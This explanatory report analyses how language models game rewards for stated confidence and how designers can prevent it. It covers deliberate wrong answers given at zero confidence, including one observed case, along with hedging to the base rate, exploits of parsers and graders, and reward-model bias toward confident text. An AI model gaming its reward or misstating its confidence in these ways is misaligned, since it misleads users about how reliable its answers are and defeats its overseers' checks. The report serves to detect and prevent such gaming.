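# How language models game rewards for stated confidence, and how to prevent it

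## What a confidence reward is and what counts as gaming it

A confidence reward is a training signal that depends on how well a language model's stated confidence matches its results. The model answers a question and states a probability that the answer is right. A program then checks the answer and computes the reward from the result and the stated probability. The aim is to let readers use the probability to decide whether to act on an answer (at 0.9, say) or look the matter up (at 0.3). Medicine and law are the usual examples, since a confident mistake there can do far more harm than an admitted doubt.

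Any reward can encourage behaviour its designer did not intend, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Confidence rewards are more vulnerable to this than most because they depend on both a right answer and an accurate probability, and a model can sometimes score higher on one by doing worse on the other.

### How a model learns from sampled answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and a program scores each one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 responses per question. An update to the model's parameters then makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of questions the average reward rises, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines the goal of training as maximising the expected reward of a sampled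 output. The model has no good answer to copy and the score is the only measure of a good response, so training strengthens whatever happened to precede a high score. It cannot strengthen behaviour that never appears in the samples, so a loophole can go unused for a whole training run.

For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A grader, which is a program or a second model, checks the model's answer against a reference. The success probability, p, is the chance that the grader will mark the answer as correct. An attempt earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so any guess with some chance of success, even a wild one with p = 0.05, earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call models trained this way "good test-takers" in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement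 Learning*, which builds on theoretical work by Kalai and colleagues.

The same reward does not depend on the stated confidence, c, which is the probability the model gives that its answer is correct. A right answer earns 1 whether c is 0.5 or 1, so training does not push c toward any value. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Such a model serves as a correctness-only control, since the model and data stay the same and only the reward differs. Almost all of their model's stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1.0, but it was right 63% of the time.

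*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models will also be overconfident when their confidence comes from internal probabilities instead of a written number. Simple arithmetic supports this prediction. If a model picks among options at random according to its probabilities, it gets the highest expected reward by putting all its probability on the option most likely to be right, even if that option is only slightly more likely than the next.

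### Scoring a probability

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every x, a fraction x of the answers it gives with stated confidence c = x are correct. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

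Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that is right 64% of the time and writes "0.64" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. It lacks resolution, which is how far stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A measure called AUROC captures much of this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

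To train a model, one needs a score for each single response. The Brier score is the squared difference between c and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower is better. Suppose the model faces one question with p = 0.6. Its expected Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − c)² + 0.4 × c².

If the model writes c = 0.6, the expected score is 0.24. At c = 0.9 it is 0.33, and at c = 1 it is 0.40. Understating confidence by 0.3 raises the score as much as overstating it by 0.3, so c = 0.3 also gives 0.33. The expected score always equals p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term depends only on the question and the answer. The second term is the penalty for reporting anything other than p, and it is zero only at c = p.

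A scoring rule is proper if reporting c = p gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Here, an "honest" report means one where c = p, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

Some penalties meant to discourage inflated confidence reward it instead. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, suggests a penalty equal to the absolute, unsquared difference between confidence and outcome. On the question with p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 × (1 − c) + 0.4 × c, or 0.6 − 0.2c. This falls as c rises, so the best report is full certainty. The same is true for any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

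The log score is the other strictly proper rule in common use. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a right answer scores ln c and a wrong one scores ln(1 − c). Higher is better. With p = 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 averages about −0.67 and a report of 0.9 averages about −0.98. Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no lower bound. A wrong answer scores about −4.6 at c = 0.99, about −9.2 at c = 0.9999, and minus infinity at c = 1.

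### The RLCR reward and its predecessors

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model with 1 − 2(outcome − c)², a rescaled Brier score. They had first fine-tuned the model on written examples with confidence levels, but it tended to state much the same confidence for every answer, so they used reinforcement learning to make the values more varied. Their formula has no correctness term, meaning a part that rewards a right answer regardless of the stated confidence. A wrong answer with c = 0 therefore gets the same maximum reward of 1 as a right answer with c = 1.

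*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score and kept c slightly away from 0 and 1 in the calculation so that the reward stayed finite. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02. Accuracy unsurprisingly stayed at 63%, because the model wrote its answer first and training adjusted only the confidence that followed.

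Damani and colleagues wanted one training run to improve both. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a correctness term to the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)².

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the model's stated confidence c. A correct answer therefore gets 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one gets −c². If the model has probability p of answering correctly and honestly states c = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², the highest possible for that p.

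Wu and colleagues derived the same formula by imagining users who differ in caution, each of whom accepts an answer only if c reaches a personal threshold. An accepted answer counts +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a refused answer counts something in between that depends on the threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average over all users is exactly the RLCR reward. The squared error therefore measures how well a single confidence value serves users with very different tolerance for mistakes.

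On HotpotQA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a control rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% for the control. On six datasets not used in training, the gain in calibration was smaller, with an error of 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for the control. That is still a large improvement, but an error of 0.21 is high for anyone who wants to rely on the stated confidence. Newer methods start from the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

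### One response, from question to reward

In the RLCR format, a model asked "In which year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House win the Pritzker Prize?" writes, in order, its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence, each between labelled tags. Suppose the reasoning identifies Jørn Utzon and expresses doubt only about the year, and the model answers "2003" with a confidence of 0.6. A program called the parser extracts the answer and the confidence from the text. The grader then compares "2003" with the reference answer and returns 1 because they match. The reward is 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84. If the model had answered "2002" with the same confidence, the reward would have been 0 − 0.6² = −0.36.

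Each link in this chain gives a different exploit its opening.

The first way to game a confidence reward is to give a deliberate wrong answer, which is a wrong, empty or "unknown" answer with confidence near 0, given because it earns more than an attempt. Whether this works depends on the reward formula. Under RLCR, answering "unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, while an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the attempt is correct, so the model gains nothing from a deliberate wrong answer.

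The model could also answer an easier question than the one asked. For example, it can be nearly sure that "In the early 2000s" is correct when the question asks for a more precise date. If the grader accepts that answer, p rises and an honest c rises with it. The model then earns a higher reward for a less useful answer, and its calibration figures look excellent.

The model could write the same confidence after every answer. This may leave calibration intact, but the reader then learns nothing about any particular answer from the number. The parser that reads the confidence follows fixed rules, including for responses that contain two confidences, none, or one outside the range from 0 to 1. These rules decide what value enters the reward formula, and a careless rule can reward text that a human reader would find useless or misleading.

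Finally, the reward depends on the grader. Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so "2001, 2002 or 2003" would have passed if the answer was 2002. They report high precision for this check on knowledge questions, which is believable for ordinary responses but may not hold for responses that training has shaped to pass the check. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA. For mathematics they kept only problems with numerical answers, because they had found that grader errors could make training unstable. Grader errors matter even when the model does not exploit them. Since p is the chance that the grader marks an answer correct, a model can be perfectly calibrated to a bad grader and still misstate its chance of being right.

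### Gaming, honest error and honest abstention

A model games a confidence reward when its reward rises while its answers get worse or its stated confidence becomes less informative to the reader. This definition excludes models that perform badly without gaining reward, as well as successful training, where reward rises without either loss.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use a narrower term, confidence reward hacking, for when a model answers wrongly so that its confidence is well calibrated. They require that a model get the best reward by reporting its confidence honestly, and that the best attainable reward always rise with the chance of success. Proper scoring guarantees only the first requirement. Their analysis takes the grader's verdict as given and the confidence as already extracted,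 so a model could still exploit the parser and the grader even when the reward meets both requirements.

Honest errors are not gaming. A model that states 0.9 and is wrong one time in ten is reporting its confidence accurately, even though each mistake brings a penalty of 0.81 under RLCR. Overconfidence is not gaming either when the reward penalizes it. A model that states 0.9 when 0.6 would be accurate loses reward, and it probably has not learned better yet.

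Abstention is harder to classify. If the instructions allow "I don't know" and the model says it on questions it would probably get wrong, the reader learns something true and useful, and designers sometimes reward this deliberately. Abstaining is gaming if the task called for an attempt, the model had a fair chance of success, and abstaining earned more reward. Telling the two apart requires comparing the model's responses with what it could have done, and a correctness-only control is the natural baseline.

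Some cases are still disputed even then. Damani and colleagues built a version of HotpotQA in which a third of the questions lack both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should state with full confidence that there is not enough of it or speculate with a confidence near 0. A designer has to decide this before training, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in "unknown" answers is a fault.

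The evidence for some of these exploits is much stronger than for others, so this report uses three labels. "Observed with stated confidence" means someone trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, under a reward that depended on both, and recorded the behaviour. The deliberate wrong answer belongs here, since Tan and colleagues found a trained model responding "Unknown" with confidence 0. "Observed under a related reward" means the behaviour appeared in training with some other reward, and the same mechanism would raise the reward under a confidence reward too. "Argued only" means the exploit follows from a formula, or from the rules of a parser or grader, but no known training run has produced it. Exploits in this last group may still be dangerous. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether hacking appears depends on the data and the size of the model, so finding none in one small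 model is only weak evidence that a larger one is safe from it.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its success probability is 0.9 on 50 of them, 0.5 on 30, and 0.2 on 20. It answers each question as well as it can and reports its success probability as its confidence (c = p).

| Questions | p | Expected right answers | Brier score per question | RLCR reward per question |
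|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| All 100 | | 64 | 0.152 | 0.488 |

The expected accuracy is 0.64 and the Brier score with honest confidence is 0.152, so the honest RLCR reward is 0.64 − 0.152 = 0.488 per question. A model that gave the same answers but wrote c = 1 after each would have a Brier score of 0.36 and a reward of 0.28. Stating confidence honestly therefore earns 0.208 more per question, while under a plain 1-or-0 reward both models would earn the same.

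The model does far worse on the 20 hard questions than on the 30 middling ones, yet its Brier score is better on the hard ones (0.16 against 0.25), because an outcome with p = 0.2 is easier to predict than a coin toss. An answer that is certain to be wrong would score a perfect 0 if the model gave it zero confidence. Only the correctness term counters this incentive to give wrong answers. In RLCR it is large enough for every question. If the Brier term had double weight, though, an honest attempt at p = 0.2 would earn 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate wrong answer.

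## Probabilities that say nothing about the particular answer

Even if wrong answers never earn a reward, training can leave a model with confidence values that nobody can use. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 50 have p = 0.9, 30 have p = 0.5 and 20 have p = 0.2. The overall share of right answers, called the base rate, is 0.64. A model that states 0.64 for every question is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same confidence to a near-certain answer as to one that is probably wrong. This is called hedging to the base rate.

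### What a constant report costs

The Brier score does penalize this, and a standard identity shows by how much. Sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence c. Let a be the share of right answers in a group and A the share over all answers. Then, averaging over answers,

Brier score = average of (c − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The middle term, resolution, is large when the groups differ widely in accuracy, and it lowers the score. The last term, A(1 − A), is the base uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right.

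| Report on the 100 questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = p | 0 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| c = 0.64 always | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| c = 1 always | 0.130 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.360 |

The constant report's average penalty is 0.078 higher than the honest report's, and this gap equals the variance of p across the questions. The gap nearly disappears when p is similar for all the questions. If p is 0.5 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half, the variance is 0.01, so always reporting 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.23 for honest reports.

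The table also shows how much a model can gain by stating one well-chosen confidence for every answer. A model that starts out always certain gains 0.130 by always stating 0.64 instead, and only another 0.078 by learning which answers are more likely to be right. The same is true of real results. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only control of Damani and colleagues was right 63.0% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37. Replacing all its confidence values with 0.63 would have lowered the score to 0.23, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. A constant would therefore have delivered most of the improvement, although RLCR also learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the control did, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50.

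### Why training may stop at the base rate

The last step brings only a small, noisy gain in reward. Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of being right on some question and usually states 0.6. If it states 0.7 instead, its reward is 0.07 higher when the answer is right and 0.13 lower when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.01, with a standard deviation about nine times as large, so the model needs roughly 85 such comparisons before the average gain is as large as its standard error. The model must also learn which questions call for 0.7 and which for 0.5, whereas lowering its confidence from certainty helps on almost all of them at once.

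Training also needs stated confidence to vary between samples. If all the samples for a question carry nearly the same number, the reward provides little basis for favoring one number over another. Xu and colleagues' model stated much the same confidence for every answer before reinforcement learning began, and this is common. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found that Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, stated about 0.9 for almost every answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

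A model may also lack information about whether a particular answer is right. In that case the base rate is the honest confidence to report, and there is nothing to fix. To test for this, Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it writes the answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. On MMLU, the probe's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.729 for the stated confidence. So the activations contained information about the answer's chance of being right that the stated confidence left out.

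If a model never varied its confidence in the first place, hedging to the base rate is better described as unfinished learning than as gaming. But a proper scoring rule can also reward a model for losing information that its confidence used to carry. Suppose that on the 100 questions a model states 1 where the probability of a correct answer is 0.9, 0.95 where it is 0.5, and 0.9 where it is 0.2. These numbers are far too high, but they rank the questions perfectly, and the Brier score is 0.316. Stating 0.64 for every question improves the score to 0.230 but destroys the ranking. That fits the definition of gaming, even though the model would score better still by keeping the ranking and correcting the scale. The claim that a model would collapse fully to the base rate under a proper scoring rule is supported only by argument.

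### Rewards that make uninformative reports optimal

Some rewards do not favour honest probabilities over a constant stated for every answer. The simplest example is a reward for low expected calibration error. In the long run, both the honest report and the constant 0.64 have zero error. In a finite batch, the constant scores better on average, because chance makes accuracy in each confidence bin differ a little from the stated value, and these deviations add up across bins instead of cancelling. For a batch of the 100 questions, the measured error averages about 0.05 with honest reports in three bins and about 0.03 with the constant in one. Rewarding low measured error therefore encourages the model to use fewer distinct numbers.

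*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* proposes that training should not raise a model's calibration error more than a fixed tolerance above the original model's. A model can game this limit too, by reporting the base rate (its overall share of correct answers) as its confidence in every answer. No one has tested the proposal yet, so this exploit is only a theoretical argument.

The absolute-error penalty in that paper fails differently. The best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it. Over the 100 questions, the average penalty is 0.304 for honest reports and 0.24 if each is rounded to 0 or 1. The rounded confidence still shows whether an answer is more likely right than wrong, but a reader can no longer tell a 55% chance from a 99% one. If p is above 0.5 for every question, the best report is always 1, so the confidence doesn't distinguish between answers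 at all.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used absolute error with a softer target. For each question their model wrote eight responses. The target for a response's confidence was halfway between the share of the eight that were right and the response's own result, 1 or 0. (They also applied the confidence reward only to the part of the text that states the confidence.)

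In a large group, accuracy is close to p, so the incentives are easy to work out. At p = 0.7, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The median of the possible targets minimizes average absolute error, and since 70% of them are 0.85, the best report is 0.85. Its average error is 0.15, against 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7. In a group of eight, the group's accuracy varies more and the best report is about 0.81. For large groups, the best report is (1 + p)/2 when p is above 0.5 and p/2 when it is below, so a model that maximized this reward would never state anything between 0.25 and 0.75. It would still rank questions correctly, so its AUROC could still be high.

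The results fit this reasoning only partly. Ma and colleagues also trained one version with the group's accuracy as the whole target, for which a report near p is best, and another with only the response's own result, for which 0 or 1 is best. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, expected calibration error followed the predicted order, with 0.038 for the group target, 0.049 for the mixture and 0.068 for the response's own result. On the much harder AIME 2025 competition, the group target did worst by far, with an error of 0.433, compared with 0.130 for the mixture and 0.141 for the response's own result. One plausible reason is that the model almost never solves many of the hard problems, so a report of 0 on those is close to the truth. Incentives describe where training would end if it ran to perfection on its own data, which doesn't guarantee how a model trained for about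 120 steps will behave on harder questions.

### Reward models that prefer confident text

A model's stated confidence can also rise on all its answers. One cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score doesn't use a reference answer, so it depends heavily on which kinds of response the reward model has learned to favor.

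Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence by adding random confidence scores from 0 to 10 to existing responses. They gave one widely used reward model, ArmoRM, pairs of responses that were identical except for the score. When people had preferred the response, ArmoRM ranked the high-score version higher 2,884 times and the low-score version higher 89 times. When people had rejected it, the counts were 2,598 and 374. The team then put low scores on the preferred responses and high scores on the rejected ones. ArmoRM ranked the rejected response higher in 59% of these pairs, compared with 8% without scores. A second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, had a weaker bias and ranked the higher-score version first in about 60% of identical pairs.

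A model trained against such a judge can game the reward by writing a high number after every answer. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after this kind of training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models' stated confidence was spread over a range of values before training and fell almost entirely in the top bins afterwards. The evidence that the reward caused this shift is indirect, because the comparison used finished models and training could have changed their confidence in other ways. The label here is "observed under a related reward".

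Rewarding confident wording does not always have a large effect on calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a model earned up to 0.5 points for words like "definitely" and "absolutely", on top of a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers. After 750 training steps, its calibration error had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance. But the experiment measured the model's internal probabilities for the answer options, and a confidence number written by the model might have changed more.

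Leng and colleagues offer two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones. With it, calibration error on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF. The training pairs contain only scores of 7 to 10 and 0 to 3, though, so nothing in them teaches the reward model what a 5 should mean. The other remedy removes the confidence from the text, scores the bare response, and adds

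2 × (score − running average of scores) × (c − 0.5).

This bonus is linear in c, so the best c is 1 when the model's estimate of its response's score is above average, and 0 when the estimate is below average. The formula removes the bias toward high confidence but, like absolute error, still rewards extreme values of c.

### Overconfidence from dividing by the standard deviation

Sometimes the reward formula is sound but the training algorithm distorts it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely. The division puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, and it may do little harm for right-or-wrong rewards.

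Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards makes probability forecasts overconfident. They trained models to predict events with random outcomes and used the log score, which is strictly proper, as the reward. In a small simulation with 20 kinds of question, the model could state any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Under GRPO, it learned to state 0.01 for every kind with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every kind above 0.5. The expected calibration error was 0.239, and removing only the division reduced it to 0.002.

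They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. AUROC was slightly lower with the division (0.69 against 0.72), and accuracy hardly differed. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that skip the division, gave well-calibrated forecasts in both experiments.

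This happens because the rewards are divided by their spread within each group of forecasts. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the sampled forecasts are all close to 0.8. Raising a forecast by 0.01 gains about 0.0125 in log score if the event happens and loses about 0.05 if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the gain and loss cancel, so an honest forecast stays where it is. But all forecasts in the group face the same outcome, and their rewards are spread four times as widely when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the gain and loss equal in size. The forecast is then pushed up 80% of the time and down equally hard 20% of the time, so it rises. The same would happen from any starting value if the event's probability is above 0.5. In effect, the division turns the log score into an absolute-error penalty, and the calculation works out the same way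 for the Brier score.

By the definition used so far, this is a side effect and not gaming, because the model's true reward falls. If an event has a probability of 0.8, stating 0.99 gives an expected log score of −0.93, while an honest forecast of 0.8 gives −0.50.

The experiments concern outside events, so the label is "observed under a related reward". When a model states confidence in its own answers, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong, which changes the calculation but probably does not remove the problem. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.9, states confidence values near 0.9, and is trained on groups of eight responses. All eight answers are right in 43% of groups. In those groups, the rewards differ only because of the stated confidence, and dividing by their tiny spread greatly inflates the advantage of responses that state higher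 confidence. In the other groups, the reward gap of about 1.8 between a right and a wrong answer makes the spread large, so the division shrinks the penalty that should pull confidence back down. At this p, all the answers in a group of 32 are right only 3% of the time, so larger groups should reduce the problem.

Damani and colleagues left the division out when they trained RLCR. When Ma and colleagues trained their own RLCR model for comparison, in groups of eight, its stated confidence collapsed toward extreme values. They attribute this to noise in the right-or-wrong labels, but noise alone does not change which report a proper rule favours. If they kept the division, it is a likely cause, and rerunning the comparison without it would be a simple way to check.

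### How uninformative confidence shows

Expected calibration error, the metric most papers report first, can miss this problem entirely. On a test such as CommonsenseQA, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states a confidence between 85% and 100% will look well calibrated because its confidence is close to its accuracy, even though that confidence carries almost no information about which answers are right.

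The correctness-only control of Ma and colleagues was right 88% of the time on MATH-500, with a calibration error of 0.105, which looks tolerable. But its AUROC was 0.475, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance. On the harder AIME 2024, its accuracy was 40% and its calibration error rose to 0.515. The problem was already detectable from the AUROC on MATH-500.

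AUROC can also differ between models with the same calibration. On AIME 2025, RLCR and the mixed-target method of Ma and colleagues had calibration errors of 0.134 and 0.130, but AUROCs of 0.621 and 0.951. The competition has only 30 problems, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Damani and colleagues found a similar gap on larger mathematics sets, where RLCR and a separate classifier trained to judge the control's answers both had a calibration error of 0.10, but AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.78.

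AUROC can also mislead, since it depends only on the order of the numbers. Qwen3-14B reached 0.729 on MMLU while stating about 0.9 nearly every time, because small differences around 0.9 were enough to rank many answers correctly. Few readers would act differently on 0.88 than on 0.92. A histogram of stated confidence shows this problem. One spike suggests hedging or general overconfidence, and two spikes at 0 and 1 suggest absolute error or the GRPO effect. The vertical axis should be linear, because a logarithmic axis, which Ma and colleagues used to make rare values visible, also makes a very concentrated distribution look more varied than it is.

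Another check uses only accuracy and the Brier score, which most papers report. If accuracy is A, a model that always states A as its confidence has a Brier score of A(1 − A). A model can get a lower, and therefore better, score only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. A higher score does not prove that its confidence fails to separate them, because poor calibration can worsen the score even when the ranking is good, as with the reports of 1, 0.95 and 0.9 above. The comparison should use one dataset at a time, because on a mixture of easy and hard datasets a model can score better than A(1 − A) just by recognizing which dataset a question comes from.

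Confidence scores with a good AUROC may still do little to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues sampled ten responses per question and also calculated AUROC within each question that had both right and wrong responses. On Qwen3-14B, their probe scored 0.650 within questions, well below its score over all responses. It mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, and was much weaker at picking the right answer among several. That may be enough for a reader deciding whether to look something up, but it will be of little help to a program that picks the most confident of several answers.

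Another test is to add up a model's confidence in different answers to the same factual question. Only one of them can be right, so the sum should be at most 1. A model that hedges by giving each of three different answers a confidence of 0.64 reaches 1.92. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR produced sums close to 1 on HotpotQA and higher sums on datasets not used in its training. For the original Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues found sums above 2 on a third of TriviaQA questions.

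Stable confidence is poor evidence of quality. Damani and colleagues count it in RLCR's favour that a model trained with RLCR gives similar confidence each time it analyses the same answer, but a model that always writes 0.64 would also pass that test. When Xi and colleagues shuffled the multiple-choice options, the original Qwen3-14B barely changed its confidence, but only because its confidence hardly varied in general.

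### Rewarding resolution

A proper rule penalizes a constant report by the variance of p, so the most direct remedy is to train on questions that vary more in difficulty. Damani and colleagues did this on HotpotQA by removing none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from equal shares of the questions. But the model may learn only to spot the missing paragraphs. Giving the Brier term more weight also increases the penalty for a constant report, but under the RLCR formula any weight above 1 lets deliberately wrong answers score higher than real attempts on the hardest questions.

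One could instead reward the ranking itself, for example by giving a batch a point for each pair in which the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one. A constant report would then earn no more than chance. However, confidences of 0.51 and 0.50 would earn as much as 0.9 and 0.1, so the numbers would lose their meaning as probabilities. A model could also improve the ranking by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly and stating 0 confidence. Doing this on the 20 hard questions among the 100 would raise the expected AUROC from about 0.82 with honest reports to about 0.88, while accuracy would fall from 64% to 60%.

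Risk-coverage rewards are based on the error rate among the most confident answers, such as the top 20% or the top 40%. They match how people use confidence to decide which answers to accept, and they penalize deliberate errors once coverage reaches the whole set. But they too depend only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. Either reward would need a proper scoring rule beside it to keep the stated probabilities calibrated, and a correctness term large enough to make every attempt worthwhile. The evidence for these weaknesses comes from the formulas, not from experiments.

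Fine-tuning on better examples before reinforcement learning can also help. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues noticed that the uncertainty analyses written by the RLCR model were generic and rarely referred to specific steps in the solution. They therefore fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before running RLCR. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other kinds of question fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

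Instead of rewarding confidence, Xi and colleagues sampled responses from the model, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. On three factual datasets not covered in training, calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. They also tried rescaling the original confidence values with a curve fitted on TriviaQA. This cut calibration error on that dataset from 0.178 to 0.013 but left AUROC at 0.825, because rescaling did not change the order of the values. A designer who must choose between calibration and resolution therefore has some reason to protect resolution during training. Rescaling can often repair calibration afterwards, at least on familiar questions, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model always states the same number.

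The probe method requires access to the model's internals, and the model's errors carry over to the probe. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, every source of confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67.

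## How the stated confidence is read, and what format rules must enforce

The parser must turn the model's text into a number for the reward formula, even when the text contains no usable confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, if the parser always produces a number from 0 to 1 without regard to whether the answer is right, no wording can earn more on average than writing c = p. A parser exploit must therefore bypass the scoring of c, push c outside that range, or make the reading of c depend on whether the answer is right.

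None of the confidence-training papers discussed here reports a model that learned to do this, so every parser exploit below is labeled "argued only".

### What a missing confidence earns

The loophole that gains a model the most reward is easy to create by accident. It exists if the code computes the correctness reward, tries to read c, and omits the squared error when that fails. Under RLCR, an honest response then earns p² on average, while a response without a readable confidence earns p. The gain is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9, 0.16 at p = 0.2 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. On the earlier 100 questions, a model could raise its average reward from 0.488 to 0.64 by never stating a confidence, without changing its answers, and the reader would get no probabilities.

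A format penalty above 0.25 removes this gain. The threshold is proportional to the weight of the Brier term, so doubling the weight raises it to 0.5. If the log score replaces the Brier score, the threshold is ln 2, or about 0.69.

These thresholds compare omission with an honest report, but a model early in training may not yet report its confidence honestly. The correctness-only control of Damani and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA. Without a penalty, such a model would gain an average of 0.37 per question by omitting its confidence, so a penalty of 0.3 would still leave omission better than the confidence it currently states. Training could settle on omission before the model learns to state a sensible confidence. A penalty of 1 also removes this incentive, because the squared error cannot exceed 1.

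### Choosing a default

A designer can set a default reward for an unreadable confidence instead of adding a separate penalty. The table compares each default with an honest report under three formulas.

| Unreadable confidence | RLCR | Brier score alone | Log score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the confidence term | Pays, up to 0.25 | Pays, up to 0.25 | Pays, up to 0.69 |
| Total reward 0 | Never pays | Pays, up to 0.25 | Pays, up to 0.69 |
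| Treat c as 0.5 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Total reward −1 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Worst c for that answer | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Giving an unreadable response a total reward of 0 is safe under RLCR, because an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is never negative. It is unsafe with the negative Brier score alone, because 0 is the highest possible reward and an unreadable response always gets it. It is safe with the rescaled Brier score in *SaySelf*, where an honest report earns at least 0.5 on average. If RLCR's Brier term has double weight, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so an unreadable response earns more than an honest attempt on those questions. Repairing the parser alone would not help, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated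 confidence of 0 also earns 0.

Treating a missing c as 0.5 has the same effect as writing "0.5", so it is safe under any proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, omitting the number raises the expected penalty by (p − 0.5)² compared with stating p. The increase is only 0.01 at p = 0.6 and zero at p = 0.5, so the model has little reason to write a number when p is near 0.5. An overconfident model that would otherwise write 1 at p = 0.6 even gains by omitting it, because its expected penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

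Tan and colleagues count an invalid confidence as the worst possible value for the answer given, which is the bottom of the scale if the answer is right and the top if it is wrong. Any readable confidence then scores at least as well on every response, however badly calibrated the model is. Giving invalid confidences a total reward of −1 ensures the same under RLCR and under the Brier score alone, because −1 is the minimum for both. It does not under the log score, where a wrong answer at c = 0.9 scores −2.3.

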